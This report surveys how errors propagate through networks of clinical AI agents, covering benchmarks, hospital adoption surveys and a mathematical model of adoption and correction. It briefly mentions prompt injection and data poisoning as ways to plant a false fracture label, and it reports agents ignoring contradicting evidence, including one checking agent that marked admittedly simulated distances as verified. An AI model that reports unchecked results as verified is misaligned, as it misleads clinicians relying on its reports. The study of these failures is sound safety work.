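# Error propagation between clinical AI agents and its threat to patient safety

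## What clinical AI networks are and how an error can spread in them

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that performs a step of clinical or hospital work and can choose actions or use tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Hospitals use these agents to summarise patient records, schedule appointments, handle billing questions and request approvals from insurers. When one agent's output becomes another's input, the two form a clinical AI network, and a mistake by the first can change what the second does.

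Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies and counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: it works in several steps, using earlier results to guide later ones; it calls on outside tools or databases; it keeps a memory of the task from step to step; or it coordinates several modules with separate responsibilities. The survey excluded language models that only answer a single medical question, because they have none of these properties. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not as part of the definition of an agent. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "agentic", which describes a system that pursues goals without continuous human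 prompting, from "multi-agent", which describes an architecture that spreads decisions over several interacting parts.

In a hand-off, one agent passes its output to the next, either directly or through the patient record, where one agent writes an entry and another reads it later. The agent that supplies the information is upstream, and the agent that uses it is downstream. An initial error is the first wrong output, omission or planted falsehood that leads to later errors. A cascade is the resulting series of wrong outputs or actions in different agents.

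### A mislabelled fracture in the emergency department

*Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026), a short article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, describes a hypothetical case with all of these parts. A trauma centre's emergency department uses three agents to deal quickly with fractures of the long bones, such as the thigh bone. Agent A screens the X-ray and classifies the fracture. It sends its label at the same time to agent B, which prioritises patients for rooms, and to agent C, which helps with triage (ranking patients by urgency) and with allocating resources across the department. Agent A then labels a complex fracture as simple.

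Agents B and C may treat the label as accurate and act on it. B might move the patient down the list for a room, and C might direct staff to someone else. Both decisions would be sensible for a simple fracture, so neither looks wrong by itself. A doctor who glances at the screen sees two agents in agreement, but both relied on the same single reading of one X-ray. Athni argues that downstream agents can reinforce each other's decisions in this way, and that the first model in a network therefore has undue influence over the rest.

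Agent A might not qualify as an agent by itself under the definition of Xu, Li and colleagues, which excludes systems that only make a static prediction. It matters here because other agents act on its output. A plain image classifier of a kind that hospitals have used for years can introduce the first error into a network of much newer systems.

The example also shows how an error, which is a wrong output, differs from harm, which is an injury to a patient. Agent A makes an error when it produces the wrong label, but the patient is harmed only if the longer wait or the missing staff leads to an injury, for instance because surgery comes too late to save full use of the leg. Barriers, meaning any checks, limits or human decisions that can stop an error from going further, may prevent the injury. Athni proposes that the on-call radiologist review the case both before and after agent A classifies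 the fracture, and a nurse who looks at the leg may be another barrier. Some errors will therefore injure nobody, so the number of wrong outputs in a network is a poor guide to the number of injured patients.

Agents can shorten the path from an error to patient harm. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, compare a transcription error in an older tool with the same error in an agentic workflow. The older tool produces a flawed note, while the agentic workflow may go on to place medication orders before a clinician intervenes.

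The label "simple" could also come from an attacker rather than from a misreading by agent A. Athni mentions two families of attack that could do this. Prompt injection places text or image content in an AI system's input to change its behaviour, and data poisoning corrupts the data on which a system trains or later relies. Poisoning would be the more likely route to agent A, because a narrow image classifier does not follow written instructions. Prompt injection could also work if the hospital had built agent A on a language model that reads images. In either case, agents B and C would receive the same label and make the same decisions as before, because the label carries no sign of where it came from. However, an attacker can choose the patient, the label and the moment, and can repeat the attack, so the hospital needs different defences.

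### What Moltbook adds

Athni's emergency department is hypothetical, so his main evidence that agents spread one another's mistakes comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write the posts and replies. It launched in January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March. According to Athni, when a first post contained a misleading statement, later agents reinforced it in their replies, which amplified the error across the thread. He also describes agents that took on roles as leaders, rivals and subordinates. He infers from this that accidental errors could spread similarly between agents in health care, and that a triage agent might come to override the diagnostic agents upstream of it.

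This inference is weak, partly for reasons Athni himself gives. He notes critics' findings that human prompting, engagement bait and tainted training data drove many of the most sensational discussions, and he accepts that human tampering may explain the apparent hierarchies. If a person prompted an agent to endorse a post, we can learn little from the endorsement about how agents behave unprompted. Athni also does not report how often agents repeated or corrected false statements. He cites a Forbes column for the claim that swarm-like behaviour amplifies mistakes, but it was published on 30 January 2026, the same month the site launched.

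Moltbook was also not a clinical setting. An agent on a social site can reply to anything, and a false post there doesn't affect a patient's care. Agent B has one fixed task and works among staff who can see the patient. These are advantages, but agent B may also have no information about the fracture except the label, whereas an agent on Moltbook could ignore a misleading post. At most, Moltbook suggests that agents can repeat each other's mistakes, and it gives no basis for estimating how often clinical agents would.

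Reviews of the health care literature do not yet fill this gap. Xie and colleagues found 21 articles on the ethics of multi-agent systems in health care and identified error propagation as one of seven main problems. Eight of the articles were themselves reviews, and the material was too qualitative to yield any rates.

### Four ways to connect agents

A network's topology, the pattern of connections between its agents, determines which agents read a wrong output. Four basic patterns cover most designs. In a layered chain, each layer of agents passes its output to the next, as agent A does with B and C. In a shared pool, all agents write to and read from a common store, so a wrong label there is available to every agent that consults it. Under a central leader, one agent assigns subtasks to the others, collects their results and decides the final output. In a decentralised network, agents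 exchange outputs as equals, and no single agent decides the final output.

Xu, Ko and Kvedar call the leader-led design "vertical" and the peer-level design "horizontal". In their view, the vertical design is weak because it depends on the leader's competence, and the horizontal design is weak because it is hard to trace who is accountable for a result. Actual systems can mix the patterns. For example, a chain whose agents all save their work to the patient record is also a shared pool. Experiments are needed to determine how much each pattern helps or hinders the spread of an error.

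### How far hospitals have gone by late 2026

Most American hospitals now use AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. It estimates that 81% of hospitals used AI and that 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or other content. An earlier study estimated that 32% used generative AI in 2024. These are the best independent figures available, but they do not separate agents from simpler tools or show whether a hospital has connected its tools to one another.

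Most figures on the use of agents come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, and they vary widely. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for health security and AI strategy, conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. A survey by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review in *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* (2026), found a similar share piloting agents, 43%, but only 3% with agents in live workflows. One-third of its respondents had no plans to explore agents in the next one to two years. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that 52.7% of 182 health care operators had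 at least one live agentic workflow.

The surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents, so 3%, 28% and 52.7% cannot be read as growth over the course of 2026. Black Book selected its panel by role and warns that the results are not national adoption rates. In an older survey of 605 leaders by Google Cloud, which sells the technology, 44% of executives reported active use, according to the American Hospital Association's *3 Tech Partnerships That Could Streamline Health Care* (2025). That sample included life science firms as well as health care providers. The surveys support the conclusion that pilots are common and that some organisations have moved to routine use. How many have done so is unknown, and the organisations themselves may not know, since 72% of the leaders in the Imprivata survey reported deployments of AI tools or agents without formal approval from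 the IT department.

Xu, Ko and Kvedar found in their map of the evidence that most early deployments handle administrative work, including scheduling, billing and prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). Clinical use is more tentative. The research firm KLAS gathered views from 3,370 respondents at 1,742 organisations during 2025. Few had scaled up AI, and most remained cautious about high-risk clinical uses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. Of the 29 agents that Xu, Ko and Kvedar list, 20 have no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine have only early evidence from observation, simulation or benchmarks, and none has had a prospective study of its effect on clinical work. Ardic, writing in November 2026, likewise finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

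The clinical agents already in use mostly prepare or review information. At Hackensack Meridian Health, a note-summarising agent produced more than 17,000 summaries for over 1,200 clinicians in its first months, according to the American Hospital Association. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (2026) describes agents at Ochsner Health that continuously review the patient panels of primary care practices. It also describes plans at Duke Health for agents that would coordinate cardiology care.

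Networks of clinical agents are harder to find, though interest in them is strong. In a Deloitte survey of 100 technology executives at health systems and health plans, 82% of the early adopters gave priority to multi-agent systems, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* (2026). One small working example is Ergo Visit, from Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. In this system, an AI charting tool for clinicians called Art works with a patient-facing tool called Emmie to list possible topics for an appointment. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that the system was live at Ochsner and with five other physicians. The physician receives the topics as suggestions and decides how to use them before a mistake by either tool can affect the patient's care.

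Connections across organisational boundaries are at an even earlier stage. In October 2026, Epic launched a feature that lets its agents retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). In 2027, it plans to let outside agents connect to its software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to data and tools (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Epic has not specified which clinical functions those agents will be able to access.

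For now, the clearest case of automation on both sides is the phone call about a bill. SuperDial, a company whose AI agents phone insurers for health care providers, claims more than 10 million completed calls, some of them answered by the insurers' own automated voice systems. It says a successful call to one of these systems takes about four minutes, compared with 17 or more when the agent has to reach a person, though nobody has independently confirmed this. A wrong answer about a patient's cover could pass from one organisation to another without any human hearing it. Organisations can also exchange data automatically without agents. Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live* describes real-time checks on prior authorisation that run through a standard software interface. Both examples concern payment, and neither involves one hospital's agent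 acting on a diagnosis from another's.

A network may form inside a single hospital without anyone planning it. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with at least one AI use had an average of about nine of 16 possible uses. Across all the hospitals, 73% used AI to write up clinical encounters, 45% to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart and 33% to summarise the chart for handovers between nurses. If an AI-written note contains the wrong drug and a clinician signs it without noticing, the summarising tool can pass the mistake to the next nurse, even though the hospital never linked the two programs. Many of these tools are not agents in the strict sense, and the survey did not measure how often one tool uses another's output.

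## How one agent's mistake becomes another agent's decision

AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes, sometimes record the wrong drug. *One note in three* (2026), a check of notes from three scribes already in use, reports a case in which the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps but the scribe listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

Suppose the hospital also has one agent that keeps medication lists up to date and another that checks new prescriptions against those lists. The list agent copies nifedipine from the note. Nothing in the note suggests that the drug name was hard to hear, so the agent treats it like any other entry. A month later, a doctor prescribes a blood thinner. The checking agent finds no ibuprofen on the list, so it doesn't warn the doctor that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner increases the risk of bleeding.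 Nifedipine might have looked odd for a patient with no diagnosis of high blood pressure, but neither agent checks the drug against the patient's diagnoses.

The second half of this story is hypothetical, but it shows how a mistake passes through a hand-off. An error arises, any uncertainty about it disappears, and the downstream agent takes it as fact. This leads to an action or a missed action, and evidence against the error goes unused. Researchers have observed each of these steps, though mostly in simulations and seldom between two clinical agents.

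### From an uncertain output to an action

Uncertainty often disappears before the hand-off. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agentic systems on 750 real patient cases and found that every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. A nurse at a shift change can hear a colleague hesitate over a drug name, but a medication list records doubt only if its designer adds a field for it.

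The downstream agent then has only the wording to judge by. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a large study of how language models handle health misinformation. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. A model may therefore repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

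*PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in an electronic health record, describes an agent's handling of a patient with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone because the pituitary gland fails to stimulate them. The agent retrieved the relevant diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It then saw a raised level of renin, an enzyme from the kidneys, and confidently reclassified the illness as Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves are damaged. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that doctors do not use for the secondary form and that can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload. The agent also left out of its output a diagnosis code it had retrieved.

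A single agent did all of this. In a network, the damage could be harder to see, because a prescribing agent might receive only the words "Addison's disease". Given that diagnosis, fludrocortisone would be a sensible choice, just as a lower priority was sensible for agent B's "simple" fracture.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the steps before it were sound. Chatrath and colleagues found that up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited. In their narrative review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend checking each transition separately, from retrieving the data and identifying the patient to interpreting results and calling for human help.

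### How accidental errors begin

Misreading is the most familiar kind of initial error, and it often produces no warning. In *EHR-Complex* (2026), a benchmark in which agents query hospital databases, misunderstandings of the request accounted for 38.0% of the failures of one model, Kimi-K2.5. For example, an agent may select the wrong hospital admission, receive a valid answer about the wrong stay, and continue. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) found the same kind of failure in a newer model, GPT-5.4, which failed without any technical tool error on 20.2% of clean requests and 42.4% of requests with added noise. A hospital that monitors its agents only for error messages would miss these failures.

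An omission is harder for the next agent to detect than a false statement, because there is nothing to question. If a discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, an agent that reads only the summary may treat the patient as having no allergies. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences to evaluate AI-written notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source). Even at these low rates, a long note may contain errors, and the clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.

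Stale data are values that were once correct. Yesterday's low potassium result could lead an agent to order a supplement for a patient whose level has since returned to normal. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested this kind of error by fault injection, which means deliberately inserting a known error to see what happens. They gave agents in a simulated record system outdated observations, another patient's data, conflicting sources and several technical faults. Across nine model configurations, the agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the faulted runs, counting only tasks that the same configuration had solved without a fault. These figures combine all the fault types and don't show the failure rate for stale data alone. The models were also small by current standards.

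Some faults leave an agent unable to determine whether its action took place. Zhan and colleagues let a write to the record succeed but told the agent that the outcome was unknown. When the system simply retried the write, one model created duplicate entries in 51 of 60 cases. A downstream agent would have no obvious reason to suspect that two identical orders came from one decision.

A fabricated statement, unlike a misreading, has no source. The scribes in *One note in three* sometimes invented identifying details when the patient's name was inaudible or nobody had stated the sex. One note turned a man who gave his name as John Smith into "a 32-year-old woman". Another called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no patient record to consult, and a hospital that fills in names and sexes automatically would avoid this problem. But an agent that guesses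 at a missing name or sex may also guess at details that no record can supply.

### When the data belong to another patient

A wrong-patient error can make every later step wrong even if each agent does its own job well. Baydili and colleagues warn of this spread and cite recent work on silent failures involving patient identity. The experiment in the preprint *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* best fits their description. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, attributes the preprint to Klang and colleagues.

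The experiment used emergency department data from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of real hospital records. Agents had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of hospital visits into patient records, and they could enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure. Each agent received ten records from the same patient. The researchers then altered one of the ten by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or changing the age. The experiment covered six models and 1.2 million tool calls.

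The agents missed most of the alterations. GPT-4.1 flagged a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. Its smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, caught 4.4% of swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the changes to record numbers or ages. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The codes could be accurate, but the agents filed them under the wrong person, an error that an audit would miss if it checked only whether each code matched its visit.

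The result depends on the task. A model copying codes has little reason to consider who the patient is, and a one-digit change can be a harmless typing error. But a hospital agent will often have a similarly narrow job, and a one-digit error in a record number is easy to make.

### An experiment with one wrong value

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested what agents do with a plausible result for the wrong query. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Each agent did each task twice, once normally and once with software that intercepted its first tool call and changed one argument, a value that tells the tool what to look up. The new value was valid but wrong, such as another patient's identifier, a related drug or a date 180 days away. Because the software made the change after the agent sent its request, the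 agent could discover it only by examining the result.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. The error rate was high even in the normal runs, partly because the test software did not show agents the format that each tool expected. Many of the corrupted calls also never ran. Gurram therefore looked separately at 376 pairs in which the altered run had no technical failures. The agents solved 277 of these tasks in the normal run, but failed 186 of those 277 (67.1%) in the run with the wrong value.

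This figure is close to an adoption rate, the probability that a downstream agent given a wrong input produces a wrong output. It still applies poorly to hospitals because Gurram tested single agents with simulated tools, and only some of the tasks were medical. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old. An earlier version of the paper reported a propagation probability of about 0.62, but Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring behind it did not measure propagation. This makes it unsuitable for calculating how errors grow over many hand-offs.

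Gurram describes recovery, in which an agent notices the wrong result and repeats the call correctly, as rare, but does not report how often agents noticed the error. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, 157 of them because the agent never made the call with the correct value. In another 39, the agent refused to answer. The scoring counts a refusal as a failure, though in a hospital it might be the safest response, since it would pass the question to a person.

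"Rare" may be too strong, however, because 91 of the 277 tasks in the group of 376 pairs still ended correctly. A run fails if the agent never corrects the wrong value, so the agent probably made a proper call later in most of these cases. We don't know whether it recognised the problem or just happened to repeat the call.

The experiment also shows why people may underestimate this kind of error. Gurram asked three language models to judge the final answers against short descriptions of the tasks. On the same pairs, the judges found an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points, while a program that checked the tool calls and values found an increase of 22 points. An answer about the wrong patient can be fluent and complete, so a reader who sees only the answer is unlikely to notice the error.

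### Contrary evidence that agents leave unused

Agents often have the information they need to catch a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the first error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The tasks were question-answering and programming problems from public collections, not clinical tasks, but the study is useful here because it followed errors through complete runs, usually with several agents exchanging messages.

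The researchers recorded a median of five hops between an error's origin and its symptom, meaning the final wrong output or the end of the run. A hop is any reuse of the wrong information, including by the same agent, so five hops can involve fewer than five hand-offs. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and an action followed. In ten runs, the first error was in the hand-off itself. A managing agent garbled the task or substituted a different one when giving it to its team, so the team could work carefully on the wrong task.

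Fabrications surfaced sooner than misread observations, after a median of 5 steps compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues explain that other agents usually accepted and reported a fabricated fact within a few turns, but tended to carry a misread observation further before it surfaced. If clinical agents behave similarly, a misread scan could shape more decisions than an invented finding before anyone notices. The comparison rests on only 25 fabrications and 10 misreadings, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

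In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on it in just seven runs. In 41 they had it in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 14 runs an agent voiced uncertainty, for example by asking others to verify a claim, and no agent followed up.

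Even when agents responded to a problem, they did not fully remove the wrong information in any run. They usually changed their next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. In the medication example, the equivalent would be cancelling one faulty prescription check but leaving nifedipine on the list.

The sample contains only failed runs, so seven in 68 is not the rate at which agents correct mistakes. The study leaves out any run that succeeded after an agent spotted a contradiction. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the researchers have not measured how far human annotators would agree with it. They did compare its results with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 52. A contradiction may also be easier to see in a finished log than it was during the run.

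### Misleading hints in simulated consultations

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used a network of five agents, all based on GPT-4.1, to simulate consultations drawn from 214 cases in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. One agent played the patient, one the doctor and one a specialist. A fourth supplied test results, and the fifth injected hints meant to imitate a human's intervention.

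The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after every turn. The researchers looked for "fault points", where the diagnosis changed sharply from one turn to the next. They measured this change with cosine similarity, which is lower when two texts differ more in meaning, and took the lowest 10% of scores as fault points. Many occurred early in the conversation with the patient or the specialist. At the fault points, the fifth agent suggested a medical specialty and a narrower category of illness, which were either right or wrong for the case.

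Without hints, the doctor agent diagnosed 58% of the 214 cases correctly, but its baseline in the main comparison was 50%. Correct hints raised accuracy to 56%, or 60% if they came with reasons, and misleading hints lowered it to 48%. The researchers call these effects nearly symmetrical, but a two-point drop is weak evidence of harm. The study's separate test of cognitive biases used 50 cases and had the same baseline. If the main comparison used those same cases, the drop amounts to one fewer correct diagnosis.

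A smaller test found a much larger effect. In 25 cases with fault points in both conversations, misleading hints during the patient's part of the consultation cut accuracy from a baseline of 60% to 32%, a drop of 28 points. The paper's abstract, however, reports a drop of up to 6%. Correct hints in both conversations raised accuracy to 76%. With so few cases, each diagnosis changes accuracy by four percentage points.

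A third comparison, which tested hints at one, two or three fault points, also has a problem. It reports a baseline of 19%, which its 25 cases cannot produce. Even misleading hints appear to improve on that baseline, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether repeated errors do more damage.

The study still gives reason to think that timing matters, since an agent that has not settled on a diagnosis may be easier to mislead. But its main results include no comparison with the same hints given at stable points in the conversation. The misleading hints also made the doctor agent request more tests and disagree with the specialist more often, so a wrong input can lead to extra procedures and delay even if the final diagnosis is right.

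### Why a downstream agent may correct an error

An agent can reject a wrong input if it has evidence from a different source. In one of Liu and colleagues' consultations, a misleading hint suggested viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain, because the patient was confused, feverish and stiff. The patient was also sweating, had rigid muscles and took haloperidol, an antipsychotic. These facts pointed to neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotics. The doctor agent agreed to consider encephalitis but continued to consider the syndrome too. If the hospital had given the agent only the suggested diagnosis, the agent would have had no evidence against it.

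Strong recent models can use this kind of evidence well. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health agents in conversations with patients, reports that GPT-5.5 declined to provide a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma, which these drugs can worsen. Sonnet 5 declined a request for the opioid oxycodone because the record showed that the patient was taking buprenorphine, which can interfere with it. The leading agents passed the safety assessment in 97% to 99% of conversations, while the weakest failed it in roughly one in six. These requests came from patients, though, and an agent may be less sceptical of a diagnosis that another agent presents as established fact.

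An implausible value is also easier to reject than a plausible one. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, the patient had a rectal mass and daily bleeding, and the injected hint was diabetes. The doctor agent kept asking about the mass and the bleeding despite receiving the hint repeatedly. The patient-identity experiment fits this pattern, since GPT-4.1 caught some completely swapped headers but no one-digit changes. The errors most likely to pass through a hand-off may therefore be ordinary ones, such as a believable but wrong dose or a common drug with a similar name.

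Telling agents to verify their input had mixed results in tests by Zhan and colleagues, who gave agents a checklist for confirming the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of any change to the record. With faults present, the checklist raised the success rate of Ministral-3-8B from 49.0% to 59.9%. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, from 70.0% to 69.4%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 51.2%. Larger models might follow such a checklist better.

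Attaching data from the authoritative record without sorting it for the agent also made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rate was 71.0%. Success rose to 92.2% when software re-read the record and checked it before the agent saw the result. The software also repaired other faults, but removing only the checks on what agents read lowered success by about 7 to 16 percentage points in these three models. For errors such as stale results or another patient's data, automatically rechecking the source was more reliable than asking the agent to be careful.

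Rechecking a source helps only if the source is correct. In the medication example, the signed note already contains the scribe's mistake, so an agent that checks the drug against the note will find nifedipine again. It would need the consultation recording, the pharmacy's dispensing history or the patient's answer to discover that the drug was ibuprofen.

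## How to calculate the growth of an error along a chain

The scribe, the list agent and the checking agent in the medication example form a chain of three. Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability r, all n steps succeed with probability r^n. If every agent is right 98% of the time, three agents are all right in about 94% of cases, five in 90% and twenty in 67%.

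The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. Agents that share a language model may violate this assumption by failing on the same cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore advises engineers not to multiply reliabilities unless they have evidence of independence. In a chain, shared failures usually make the formula underestimate reliability. If five agents each fail on 2% of cases, multiplication gives a success rate of 90.4%. The actual rate would be 98% if all five failed on the same cases, and 90% if no two failed on the same case.

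*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows how to calculate a minimum reliability for a chain from a limited number of test runs, without assuming how the failures are related. It also proves that more data will not correct an estimate based on the wrong model of that relationship. A larger sample shrinks the margin of error but not the error caused by the model, so the estimate becomes more precise but still misses the true value.

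The r^n formula also assumes that no agent corrects another, which is often false. For example, one doctor agent kept neuroleptic malignant syndrome in mind despite a misleading hint.

### Adding correction to the estimate

An agent's output can be wrong because its input was wrong, or because the agent made a new error on a correct input. Let p(k) be the probability that agent k's output is wrong, a the adoption rate, and e the probability of a new error. The probability for the next agent is then

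p(k+1) = a·p(k) + e·(1 − p(k))

The first term covers cases where agent k was wrong and the next agent adopted the error. The second covers cases where agent k was right and the next agent made an error of its own. No agent precedes the first, so p(1) = e.

If a = 1, no agent corrects anything, and the result equals 1 − r^n with r = 1 − e. If a is below 1, the probability levels off at e/(1 − a + e), where corrections balance new errors. This limit comes from setting p(k+1) equal to p(k) and solving. The table uses e = 2%, and all its numbers are illustrative rather than measured from real agents.

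| Adoption rate | Agent 1 wrong | Agent 2 wrong | Agent 5 wrong | Agent 20 wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Correcting errors can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose a hospital has five agents that never correct one another, and it can make only one improvement. Halving each agent's rate of new errors from 2% to 1% would lower the share of wrong final outputs from 9.6% to 4.9%. Getting the agents to reject half of their wrong inputs would lower it to 3.7%. In a chain of two or three agents, however, halving the rate of new errors would help more, because there are fewer later agents to correct an error.

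More sceptical agents may also reject correct inputs, which raises e. Lowering a from 0.9 to 0.5 would not help a chain of five if it also raised e from 2% to about 4.4%.

The table covers only the final output. With e = 2%, at least one of five agents makes an error in 9.6% of cases, whatever the adoption rate. A later correction may fully repair a draft report, but if the second agent has already ordered a drug, a correction by the fourth may come too late.

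A single average for a can also mislead. Suppose the next agent always catches half of the new errors because they are implausible, but no agent ever catches the other half because they are plausible. The average adoption rate for new errors is 0.5, but the plausible errors accumulate, so the fifth output would be wrong in 5.8% of cases instead of 3.7%, and the twentieth in about 19% instead of 3.8%.

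A hospital could estimate e from runs with correct inputs and a from fault injection. The nearest existing figure for a, Gurram's 67%, does not come from hospital agents. Until better figures exist, ranges reflect the uncertainty better than single values. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives each agent an interval of failure probabilities and calculates an interval for the whole system. In the simple model above, if e lies between 1% and 4% and a between 0.5 and 0.9, the fifth output is wrong in 1.9% to 15.1% of cases.

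Records from daily use could narrow these ranges. Pan and colleagues describe a model from research on driverless cars that splits each component's error rate into errors that begin in that component and errors triggered by others elsewhere. Its developers planted errors in a simulator, so they knew where each one began. Fitting the model to AI agents would require long-term logs of hand-offs, checks, failures and how often the agents were used, which Pan and colleagues say the literature still lacks.

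### How far an error spreads

Propagation depth is the number of successive hand-offs an error crosses, and cascade radius is the number of downstream agents or steps it corrupts. If agents B and C both adopt agent A's wrong fracture label, the depth is one and the radius is two. In an unbranched chain where every agent reads only the previous output, the two numbers are the same unless an agent corrects the error.

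The adoption rate, a, gives a rough forecast of an error's radius. If the later agents make no new errors, a mistake by the first of five agents corrupts an average of a + a² + a³ + a⁴ later outputs. This average is about 3.1 outputs when a = 0.9 and about 0.9 outputs when a = 0.5.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cascade radius in chains of three to seven arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers planted one error at the first step. When the error was a failed tool, the model did the arithmetic itself and the radius was zero at every length. Three other faults, including false information in the context and conflicting outputs from other agents, corrupted every downstream step by the researchers' count, so the radius rose from one to five as the chains grew. Ambiguous instructions produced a radius in between, because the model sometimes guessed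 what they meant. Excluding tool failures, the average radius rose from 0.93 to 4.67.

The same model therefore had an adoption rate of nearly zero for one kind of error and nearly one for another. Retrying did not fix the three worst faults, because the model received the same faulty input each time. But Chen and colleagues point out that the growth of errors with chain length is partly built into the task. A wrong number spoils every later sum that depends on it, whereas a wrong drug name may not affect an agent that books appointments. When the researchers reworded the same calculations as a loan application, the model's success rate after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%.

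Amplification compares the amount of error at the end of a chain with the amount at the start. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) divides the last agent's hallucination score by the first agent's, so a result above 1 means the error grew. In its chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of 0.644. The study used three different language models and questions from ten fields. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it had more information than an agent that receives only a label.

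Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents appear to have lost some correct information along with the false claims. The score itself depends partly on a language model's judgment.

An amplification factor also depends on the first agent's error rate. With a = 0.5 and e = 2%, the error rate moves towards 3.8% along the chain, so later agents reduce the error if the first agent is wrong 20% of the time but increase it if the first agent is wrong 1% of the time. A factor measured in a chain with a weak first agent is therefore a poor guide for a hospital whose first agent is good.

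### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

The simple model gives every agent the same adoption rate and treats each output as either right or wrong. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It estimates how strongly each agent responds to an error and combines the estimates to predict how much the final answer will change.

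The researchers take measurements from paired runs, putting the same question through the same agents twice, once clean and once with a planted error, such as a changed date. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The clean run does not have to be correct, because the scores measure only the difference between the two runs.

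From these scores, the researchers fit two matrices (grids of numbers) for each agent, an input map and a response map. The input map estimates how the planted error and the changes in upstream outputs combine to change what the agent reads. The response map estimates how much of that change reaches what the agent writes. In the simplest case, a value of 0.5 means that the agent halves the change. Other values link different kinds of error, for instance when a false fact in the input leads an agent to invent details in its output.

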